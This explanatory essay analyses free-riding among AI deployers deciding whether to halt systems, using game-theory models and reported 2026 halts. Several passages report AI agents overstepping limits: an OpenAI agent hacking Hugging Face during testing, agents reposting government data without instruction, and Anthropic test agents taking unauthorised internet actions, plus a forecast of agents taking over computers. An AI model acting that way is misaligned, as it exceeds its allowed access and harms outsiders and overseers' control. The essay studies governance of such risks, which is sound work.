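# Free-riding on precaution when each deployer decides for itself whether to halt an AI system

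## What it means to halt an AI system, and whom a halt protects

Free-riding on precaution is a collective action problem. Several parties would all be safer if each took a precaution, but each does better by leaving it to the others, so too few take it. Economists have studied this pattern in vaccination and pollution, and it can also arise among organisations that run AI systems. An organisation that switches off a system that may be dangerous loses income and a working service, while much of the added safety goes to rival firms, to strangers whose computers the system might have broken into, and to the public.

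### Deployers and providers

A deployer is an organisation that runs an AI system under its own authority, whether it built the system or bought access to it. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, applies it to any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. One company can be both, because the Act also counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service.

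A laboratory is a deployer whenever it runs its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes models at work inside the company's research clusters, some of which can execute code or use tools with internet access. A bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought is also a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the part of the Act on deployers' duties, lets financial institutions meet their duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules of financial services law. Hospitals can be deployers too. According to a comment quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, some hospitals in Britain were piloting Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, when the company switched it off in June 2026.

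The bank and the hospital can stop only their own use, while a provider that hosts the model on its own servers can stop everyone's. A provider that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can no longer do this, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

### The forms a halt takes

A halt is any stop in the use of an AI system, in whole or in part, for a time or for good. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a catalogue of the options for developers who discover that a model already in use is dangerous. They borrowed their approach from incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the options into five groups:

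- restrictions on particular users
- caps on how often anyone may query the model
- removal of capabilities or features
- bans on certain uses
- shutdown, which runs from pulling the model off the market to destroying it

A developer can mix them. In one of their invented scenarios, a company brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

Several of these options have since been used, the most drastic being full shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company was disabling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a government order, while its other models kept running. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access was back by 1 July.

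A deployer can also withdraw one function and leave the rest. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on computers as well as answering questions, hacked another AI firm during testing (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet tools. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly soon.

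Restricting who can use a system is milder still, and a company may have mixed motives for doing it. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to a select group of large firms. The company cited security, but Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. If the speculation was right, Anthropic gave up less business than it seemed to, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

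Developers can hold back a system before any customer depends on it. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with its model Astra because of the model's hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers can also pause training. This can halt a system that is already acting, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, sometimes with real tools, and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI paused this kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic later paused some of its own after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

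The measures in the 2023 catalogue now appear mostly in the "frontier safety frameworks" that AI companies write for themselves. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), with responses ranging from access restrictions to pauses in development or deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts commitments to delete a model's weights with commitments merely to pause development. Some companies commit to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" and counts the "may" as a weakness.

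Europe has added a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories fully assess a model's risks before placing it on the market. If they find the risks unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess again. The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the legal obligations behind it, so the Code doesn't cover most banks and hospitals, though the AI Act separately requires deployers to suspend certain high-risk systems.

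O'Brien and colleagues wanted a standard approach across the industry. There was still none three years later, in July 2026, when the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* called for tested playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators that would cover when to revoke access or roll back to an earlier version.

### What a halt costs

The bill depends on the form.

| Form of halt | Lost revenue | Interrupted services | Switching | Restarting |
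|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All income from the system | Every product built on it | Customers need a substitute at once | Repair, testing, winning customers back |
| One function withdrawn | Income tied to that function | Only work that uses it | Workarounds, if any exist | Review of each affected task |
| Some users restricted | Fees from those shut out | Only those users | They look for another supplier | Vetting and readmission |
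| Delayed release | Future sales | None yet | Would-be customers may choose a rival | Proof that the system is ready |
| Paused training | None at first; later models arrive late | None for customers | Staff and computers need other work | New safeguards and fresh checks |

The most obvious cost of a halt is lost revenue. A deployer that sells a service loses income during the outage, and afterwards too if customers move to a competitor. Its contracts may also require it to pay refunds, or penalties for missing a promised minimum uptime.

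Interrupted services are a different sort of loss, because much of the harm falls on other people. Products built on a model break when the model is withdrawn, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries this could lead to loss of life. So a halt can hurt outsiders as well as protect them. A hospital that drops a useful diagnostic tool on a faint suspicion may not be helping its patients. Falling back on an older model can limit the disruption, but if that model can take in less text at once, long prompts that used to work will fail.

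Halting a system does more damage as more people and firms come to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. Forrester's *Total Recall* says the shutdown of Fable 5 probably did enterprises little damage, because the model was so new that few had built it into their products. These cases are weak evidence of how much damage it would do to switch off a model that thousands of firms have relied on for a year.

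Restarting also takes time and money. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring increases the compute used for monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) by roughly 20%. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the July hack at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause, and nobody outside the company knows the total.

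OpenAI's customer-facing work continued throughout the pause, so it lost little or no immediate revenue, but it risked losing time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the pause might put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Where the harm lands

The benefit of a halt is that it might prevent an accident. In some accidents, the loss stays with the firm that caused it. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million of its own money in under an hour.

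External harm is the part of an accident's damage that falls on anyone other than the deployer making the decision. According to a preamble clause of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, the use of an AI system "may affect persons other than the deployer", depending on the type of system. In the July hack, for example, OpenAI was running the test and Hugging Face was the victim. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, in one case posting information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The information was already public, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, so the damage seems to have been slight, but the agency had no say in whether the agents ran.

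Harm can also spread through a flaw shared by everyone who uses the same model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's maker down through the businesses that build on it. Harm from a shared flaw is external when one business's use of the model endangers another, for instance because attackers practise on one bank's system and then use the same trick against a second bank. If the model instead misprices loans at both banks and each loses its own money, neither has harmed the other.

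Lost trust is the hardest of these harms to establish. If one company's accident makes people wary of all AI products, careful companies lose business along with the careless one. Condon writes that the July hack raised fears that the whole industry was losing control, and that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI laboratories in general to slow down. This is some evidence that blame spreads, but it does not show that any other company lost customers.

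Suppose ten deployers run similar AI systems, and an accident in any one system costs each deployer $20 million and outsiders together $300 million, for a total of $500 million. The deployer whose system failed loses $20 million, and the other $480 million is external harm.

### Public goods, free-riding and equilibrium

On a street of ten wooden houses in a dry August, every household wants to light its barbecue. Any barbecue may throw a spark, and a fire in one garden would burn down all ten houses. For a household deciding whether to light its barbecue, the external harm is the loss of the other nine houses.

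A household that does not light its barbecue slightly lowers the risk of fire on its street, and that added safety is a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as something available to all that people can use without leaving less for others. The added safety meets both conditions, because the household cannot keep its neighbours from benefiting and their benefit does not reduce its own.

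Free-riding means being protected by others' precautions without taking one's own. The household that grills while the other nine eat indoors is free-riding. It may have correctly judged that one more barbecue adds only a little danger, most of which falls on its neighbours, so it need not be wicked or even careless.

If all ten barbecues are lit, a household that puts its own out loses its dinner and still lives next to nine fires. If the dinner is worth more to it than the small drop in its own risk, it keeps cooking, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no household gains by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium would hold even if all ten households preferred a street with no barbecues to a street with ten.

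Blomquist and colleagues see the same structure in AI safety. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefit, so companies and states may invest too little and rely on the efforts of others. A halt fits this description only to the extent that it protects others besides the deployer.

Some halts therefore raise no collective problem. If a trading model can lose only its owner's money, the owner weighs its own possible loss against its income and needs no promise from competitors. The owner may still misjudge the odds or act too slowly, especially when the money can be lost in under an hour. Better monitoring would help with these errors, but an agreement among rivals would not. Tay is a similar but milder case. The chatbot's toxic output mainly embarrassed Microsoft, which had good reason to act quickly.

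External harm doesn't always lead to free-riding either. A deployer will stop if its own expected loss is greater than its gain from continuing, and everyone else is then protected without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the equivalent among states using Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", meaning a group whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Free-riding becomes a problem when the deployer's own loss is too small to justify stopping but the combined loss to everyone is large enough. This could happen with a bank's trading model if its orders could set off a fall in prices across the whole market, but not if the model can lose only the bank's money.

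## The basic argument: why each deployer continues although all would gain by stopping

A deployer can understand the danger of its AI system perfectly well and still have good business reasons to keep it running. The argument that this will happen often has four premises:

1. Halting costs the deployer that halts.
2. Most of the protection goes to others.
3. Nobody makes the deployer pay for the harm it risks to others.
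4. Deployers cannot bind one another to halt.

A deployer does better by continuing if it would lose something by halting, others would get most of the benefit of halting, and nobody charges it for the danger of continuing. Deployers could solve this problem by agreeing to stop together, but only if the agreement is binding.

### The decision rule

A simple model with n deployers makes the argument exact. Over a fixed period, each deployer earns b if it continues and nothing if it halts. Each running system has a chance q of causing an accident in that period, independently of the others. If an accident happens, every deployer loses L, including those that halted, and outsiders lose H in total. These losses occur only once, even if several systems fail.

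Take one deployer, and let k be the number of others still running. If one of their systems causes an accident, the damage happens whatever this deployer does. Its own system makes a difference only if none of the others fails, and the chance of that is (1 − q)ᵏ. By running, it therefore adds q(1 − q)ᵏ to the chance of an accident. It bears only its own loss, so it continues if

b > q(1 − q)ᵏ · L

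All the deployers and outsiders together bear nL + H. The common interest favours continuing only if

b > q(1 − q)ᵏ · (nL + H)

Suppose that each of the ten deployers in the earlier example earns $1 million by continuing, and that each system has a 2% chance of causing an accident. In millions of dollars, n = 10, b = 1, q = 0.02, L = 20 and H = 300. A deployer running alone expects to lose 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and to gain 1, so it continues. The expected loss to everyone is 0.02 × 500 = 10, ten times what the deployer earns. (If customers get more from the service than they pay for it, that gain also counts in favour of running. Here it would have to exceed $9 million.)

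The same deployer fares as follows when others are running too:

| Others running | Accident chance if it halts | Accident chance if it continues | Its net result if it halts | Its net result if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 0 | +0.60 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 11.4% | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| 9 | 16.6% | 18.3% | −3.33 | −2.66 |

Continuing is better in every row and for every number in between, because (1 − q)ᵏ is never more than 1, so the deployer's own system never adds more than 0.4 to its expected loss. All ten therefore continue. The chance of an accident is then about 18.3%, and each deployer nets about −2.7, compared with 0 if all ten had halted. Outsiders expect to lose another 55.

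The two conditions also give thresholds for the risk q. If no other deployer is running a system, a deployer acting in its own interest stops only if q is above 5%. The ten deployers as a group would want that one system off if q were above 0.5%, and counting outsiders as well lowers the threshold to 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 5%, the deployer would keep running a system that the public would want off.

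### The prisoner's dilemma

The example is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. In the original story, a prosecutor separately offers two prisoners a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes are being the only one who defects, everyone cooperating, everyone defecting, and being the only one who cooperates. If halting counts as cooperating, a deployer's payoffs in those four cases are 0.60, 0, −2.66 and −3.33, which fit this order.

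Strictly speaking, this equilibrium has no free riders, because no deployer has halted. It is still a free-rider problem, because the incentive to free-ride stops anyone from halting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes such cases from those where some people contribute and others benefit without contributing.

This is a dilemma among the deployers only if their own losses from an accident are fairly large. If each deployer lost 4 in an accident instead of 20, each would net about +0.27 with all ten running. They would have no reason to want an agreement, so an industry pact would be no remedy for outsiders, who would still expect to lose 55. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about climate change. When older rich people burn fuel, most of the harm falls on the young and the unborn, so the older rich would not gain by restraining one another.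 The encyclopedia calls this worse than a collective action problem.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than AI. In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but that a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In 1916 the economist Vilfredo Pareto described a case closer to halting an AI system, in which everyone gains if all refrain from some act, but a single person who does it gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

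Mancur Olson turned these observations into a theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the first book-length study of the free-rider problem. Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, because members act on their own interests, and that the gap between the two tends to widen as the group grows. The example of the ten deployers, who together lose 200 in an accident, shows why. If there were only two deployers and each lost 100, a deployer running its system alone would expect to lose 2 to earn 1, and would switch off without any agreement. When ten deployers split the same 200, that expected loss falls below the 1 it earns, so it keeps running.

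As a remedy, Olson proposed attaching a private benefit to contributing. A union, for example, can offer its members cheaper insurance. The equivalent for AI would be some advantage that only deployers willing to halt could get.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. They argued that companies racing to be first would spend less on safety than they would like, because each would fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. They counted willingness to delay a release or abandon a project as part of responsible development, so a halt is one way of cooperating.

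They set out the choice as a table for two companies, each of which can cooperate or defect. A company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other is to do the same, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. Five things make this more likely:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the other will cooperate
- shared upside, a large gain if both cooperate
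- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- low advantage, a small gain for a company that defects alone
- shared downside, a large loss if both defect

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter account for a general audience, uses lead solder to illustrate low exposure. European rules barred electronics makers from selling in the EU unless they stopped using it, so a maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not.

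Trust alone would not solve the deployers' problem. A deployer that is certain the other nine will halt still earns 0.60 by continuing and nothing by halting. If it is certain that they will continue, halting leaves it 0.67 worse off. It therefore continues whatever odds it puts on the two cases. Trust would matter more if the deployers faced the same choice repeatedly, since each could then punish a rival that had continued when the others halted. Askell and colleagues accept that a one-off game makes the prospects look too bleak, and that in harder cases the payoffs themselves have to change.

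In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Tim Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, made the argument about this pause in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. He predicted that good intentions would not be enough, because if some companies paused, others could use the time to get ahead and would later enjoy the benefits of safer AI along with everyone else. He compared them to passengers who ride a subway without paying and to countries that keep burning coal while others cut back. He concluded that governments needed enforceable rules, with heavy fines or the power to shut down experiments.

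The public good here is the lower risk of an accident. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good, which is not quite right, since a company can refuse to serve people who do not pay. This doesn't damage his main argument, but a more serious gap does. A company that ignored the 2023 letter was free-riding only if it thought a general pause would be worth having, and Juvshik offers little evidence on whether companies thought so.

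### Is halting really costly?

A reputation for caution might be worth more than the income lost by halting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known version of this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after those recruits explained why they had turned the rivals down. He says that customers sometimes have the same effect. Being late may also have advantages. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that enters a market second can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. If caution pays well enough, b is negative and a deployer will halt without any help.

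In the same essay, however, Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Amodei and the signatories all work in the industry, and they may exaggerate both their sacrifices and the pressure they are under. A company may also give up far less by adopting a practice that impresses recruits than by switching off a product.

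Better evidence would come from comparing the income, customers and recruitment of deployers that halted with those of similar deployers that did not, over a year or more. The comparison would have to include customers lost to rivals, a loss the running example leaves out.

### Who gets the protection?

A large enough accident would also hurt the deployer that caused it, and fear of this might keep deployers careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build AI with general abilities, assumes that a catastrophe would hurt all competitors alike, rather than only a third party.

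But bearing a share of the loss is not enough to make a deployer stop. In the running example, a deployer already stands to lose 20 in an accident, but it would have to stand to lose more than 50 before it switched off, even if it were the only one running. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result in a model where a catastrophe wipes out everything that every laboratory stood to gain, yet each laboratory still counts only its own part of the danger that its speed creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to reputation. One careless developer could ruin the whole industry, but most of the loss would fall on its competitors, so it has a reason to cut corners.

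Breaking down the losses from real accidents by who bore them would show how much falls on others rather than on the deployer. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face fits the argument poorly, because OpenAI may have borne most of the measurable cost itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, while OpenAI's own investigation probably cost it several million dollars in computing. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nearly all of that would fall on others, but it is a forecast, and there are no loss figures yet for the large accidents that matter most to the argument.

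### Who pays for harm to others?

In many industries, carelessness costs companies money. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The same could happen in AI, and the payment need not be large. In the running example, a deployer that was the only one running the system would stop if it expected to pay just over 6% of the harm an accident did to others.

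Deployers may also face costs that providers escape. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The paper assumes that only the firms bear the costs of safety failures, because it is hard to hold a provider responsible for how its customers use a system. The firms are therefore willing to make the AI model safer themselves or to pay the provider to do it. But a firm's own costs may be a small part of the total. They could include the loss of angry customers but not the damage the system did to strangers' computers.

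AI deployers probably pay far less than the full cost of the harm their systems cause at present, for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Askell and colleagues add that the victims are often not the customers. For example, when software misjudges whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, the defendant suffers rather than the court that bought the software. Courts also cannot collect more than a company and its insurers have.

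To test the premise, one would divide the total fines, damages and lost contracts that followed each accident by the harm it did to others. What a deployer expects to pay matters more than what past deployers paid, because the decision whether to halt comes before the accident.

### Can deployers bind one another?

Competitors have sometimes policed themselves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. AI companies have at least said they want something similar. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for legislation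 or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds conditions under which two profit-seeking firms both pause without a binding agreement, though games like this can have several equilibria, including bad ones.

Announcing a slower pace is much easier than enforcing it. Later in September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The nuclear institute had such support, and Askell and colleagues suggest that it worked better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry because a government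 regulator backed it with real sanctions.

Without a common rule, one careful company achieves little. In Gan's model, when a single laboratory slows to the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. The running example gives a cruder version of the same result, in which one halt cuts the chance of an accident from 18.3% to 16.6% and ten halts cut it to zero.

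Negotiation is also harder when there are more deployers. A handful of laboratories can negotiate, like Hume's two neighbours, but the thousands of banks, hospitals and shops that run AI systems cannot easily do so. Dunham (2026), in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, reports one workplace expert's view that employers also face a prisoner's dilemma over deploying AI. Most of the theory concerns laboratories, and the argument is less developed for these ordinary deployers.

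If companies keep a promise that hurts their business after a rival has broken it, without a regulator forcing them to, that is evidence that deployers can hold one another to their promises well enough. It would be evidence against this if companies abandoned such promises at the first breach.

### Free-riding, ignorance, disagreement and recklessness

A deployer may keep a dangerous system running for reasons other than free-riding. It may not know about the risk, may have looked at the evidence and reached a different view, or may not care. These cases look alike from outside, so it helps to ask what would change the deployer's mind.

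A free-rider would sign an enforceable agreement that stopped everyone, itself included. In the running example, it gets 0 if everyone stops and −2.7 if everyone continues. But it would not halt just because the others had, since it could then earn 0.60 as the only one still running its system.

Anthropic is a possible example. In June 2026 the company declined to call for an immediate pause by one laboratory, according to Quartz (2026). It argued that this would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown needed several laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would argue this way, but the argument alone is weak evidence that Anthropic is in one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that by September Anthropic was winning the race, and a rule that slows everyone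 can suit the leader for reasons unrelated to safety. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic signed a binding agreement that reduced its lead.

A deployer that doesn't know the risk needs information rather than an agreement. OpenAI's training pause after the July 2026 hack fits this description fairly well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. No rival had promised to do the same. OpenAI had apparently underestimated a risk and stopped when it found out. Information does not always have this effect. If the ten deployers in the example all believed their systems were harmless and then learned that the true risk was 2%, they would keep running them despite knowing the risk.

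Honest disagreement is harder to spot, because the deployer has already seen the evidence and would turn down the agreement too. If it puts the risk at 0.1%, it thinks that running the system is best for everyone. Three years after the 2023 letter, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Any laboratory that believed this in 2023 would have refused even a binding pause, and Juvshik's diagnosis would be wrong for that laboratory. But Amodei was writing with hindsight, and his company had gained a great deal by carrying on. The same difficulty arises with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who dissented from the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Huang may sincerely think a slowdown is a mistake, but he also sells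 chips to the companies that would be slowing down.

A reckless deployer runs its system even when it expects to lose more than it gains. It might accept that the system has a 10% chance of causing an accident, expect to lose 2 in order to earn 1, and run it anyway. The closest case in these sources is a hypothetical company in OpenAI's 2019 article, which knows it has not properly tested an image-recognition model but releases it, gambling that nothing will go badly wrong. The company does this because it fears its competitors, which makes it part of a collective action problem. It would also be reckless if it would still release the model with no competitors and with more to lose than to gain. In that case, an agreement among rivals would not have stopped it.

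## When one deployer's halt makes another's more or less worthwhile

In the running example so far, a deployer earns more by continuing, whatever the others do. Many people describe competition in AI this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing doesn't serve even the racer's own interest, because it is dangerous and makes opponents more likely to race too.

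The remedy depends on which game the deployers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to halt does little without enforcement. In some other games a believable promise is enough, and in others everyone is safe as soon as one party acts.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

Precautions are strategic complements if each deployer gains more from taking them when more of the others do, and strategic substitutes if each gains less. Locking the doors of a shared house involves complements, because locking the front door achieves little if a housemate leaves the back door open. Checking on a strange noise involves substitutes, because a fourth housemate adds little once three have gone to look.

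Halts are mild complements in the running example, because each system adds more to the total risk when fewer others are running. With L (each deployer's loss from an accident) at 20, halting leaves a deployer worse off by 0.67 if the other nine keep running and by 0.60 if they all stop, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

If L rises to 55 and everything else stays the same, a deployer still earns 1 by continuing. When no one else is running a system, the deployer's system adds 0.02 × 55 = 1.10 to its expected loss, so it halts. The added loss falls to 1.01 with four others running, so the deployer still halts, and to 0.99 with five, so it continues.

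This gives two equilibria. If all ten halt, each nets 0, and a deployer that restarted alone would net −0.10. If all ten continue, each nets about −9.06, and a deployer that halted alone would net −9.14. Every deployer prefers the first outcome, but none can bring it about from the second by halting alone.

Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theory scenarios, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

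In this game, the ten deployers can all halt without fines or courts if each has good reason to believe that the others will. Suppose a deployer thinks that the other nine will either all halt or all continue. Halting gains it 0.10 if they halt and loses it 0.08 if they continue, so it halts if it puts the chance that they will halt above about 45%. With L at 20, it would continue even if it were certain that the others would halt.

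But the assurance game covers only a narrow range of losses:

| Each deployer's loss in an accident (L) | What the ten deployers do | Name of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 5.5 | All continue, and prefer this to all halting | Deadlock |
| About 5.5 to 50 | All continue, though all would gain if all halted | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 to about 60 | Either all halt or all continue | Assurance game |
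| Above about 60 | All halt, whatever they expect of one another | No dilemma |

The range widens with more deployers. With a hundred, it goes from 50 to about 370, because a deployer has very little influence over whether an accident happens when the other 99 systems are running.

A change in risk can also turn one game into another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of many rounds in which unsafe development always earns more in the current round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so a single round is a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk passes about 13%, both would do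 better by always playing safe.

### The tipping point

In the example with L at 55, if four of the ten deployers have halted, each of the six still running sees five others running and continues. If a fifth halts, each of the remaining five sees only four others running and would rather halt too.

The tipping point at five halts is unstable, because each of the five deployers that have stopped still sees five systems running and would rather restart. If those five have committed to staying off, the others will halt too. Otherwise, the outcome depends on who moves next. Once a sixth deployer halts, nobody wants to restart, and the rest stop voluntarily.

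So a binding agreement has to cover only five deployers here, because once those five halt, the others will halt out of self-interest. A regulator would have an easier job than in the prisoner's dilemma, where any deployer left out of the agreement would keep running.

### Airlines and other people's luggage

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this kind of problem among airlines. Airlines could screen bags checked in at their own desks, but hardly any screened bags transferred from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had travelled from Malta to the plane through Frankfurt and London.

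In their two-airline model, each airline has income Y and can pay c to screen its own bags. Without screening, it has a chance p of losing L to a bomb it accepted itself. It also has a chance r of losing L to a bomb from the other airline if the other doesn't screen. (Kunreuther and Heal write q for r, but q already has another meaning here.) A second bomb does no further damage. The expected payoffs are:

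| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | Both: Y − c | Airline 1: Y − c − rL; Airline 2: Y − pL |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: Y − pL; Airline 2: Y − c − rL | Both: Y − pL − (1 − p)rL |

Screening is worthwhile when c < pL if the other airline also screens, but only when c < p(1 − r)L if it doesn't. The second condition is harder to meet because an airline that has paid for screening may still lose its plane to an unscreened bag from the other airline.

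In their numerical example, p is 0.2, r is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. Screening saves an airline 200 if the other also screens, which is more than the 185 it costs. If the other doesn't screen, it saves only 180, which is less than it costs. Both airlines would rather screen, at a cost of 185 each, than both go without and expect to lose 280 each, but either outcome can persist because neither airline gains by switching alone. If screening cost between 200 and 280, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would screen whatever the other did. A cheaper scanner could therefore move them out of the prisoner's dilemma.

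The number of parties matters more if one failure can hurt everyone. A bomb can explode only once, so with ten airlines and the same figures, an airline will still screen when no other airline does if screening costs less than 180.9. A computer virus can reach every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computers lowers this cost limit to about 77 with ten machines, and the limit falls towards zero as the network grows. The ten AI deployers are more like the computers, since an accident in any system hurts all of them.

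Identical parties all end up making the same choice in this model. Real companies differ, which can help. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which one party's change of mind sets off a cascade among parties who are not alike. In the running example, with L still at 55, suppose that five of the ten deployers earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 from continuing, and the other five still earn 1. The deployer earning 0.90 halts even with the nine others running, because its system adds 0.92 to its own expected loss. Its halt makes halting worthwhile for the deployer earning 0.92, and so on until all ten have halted without any agreement among them.

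### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Whether precautions are substitutes or complements depends partly on how they combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. He added the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and the best-shot rule, under which the largest does.

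Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's walls. Under the sum rule, the wall's strength depends on everyone's total work. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the lowest stretch, because attackers will climb over there. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

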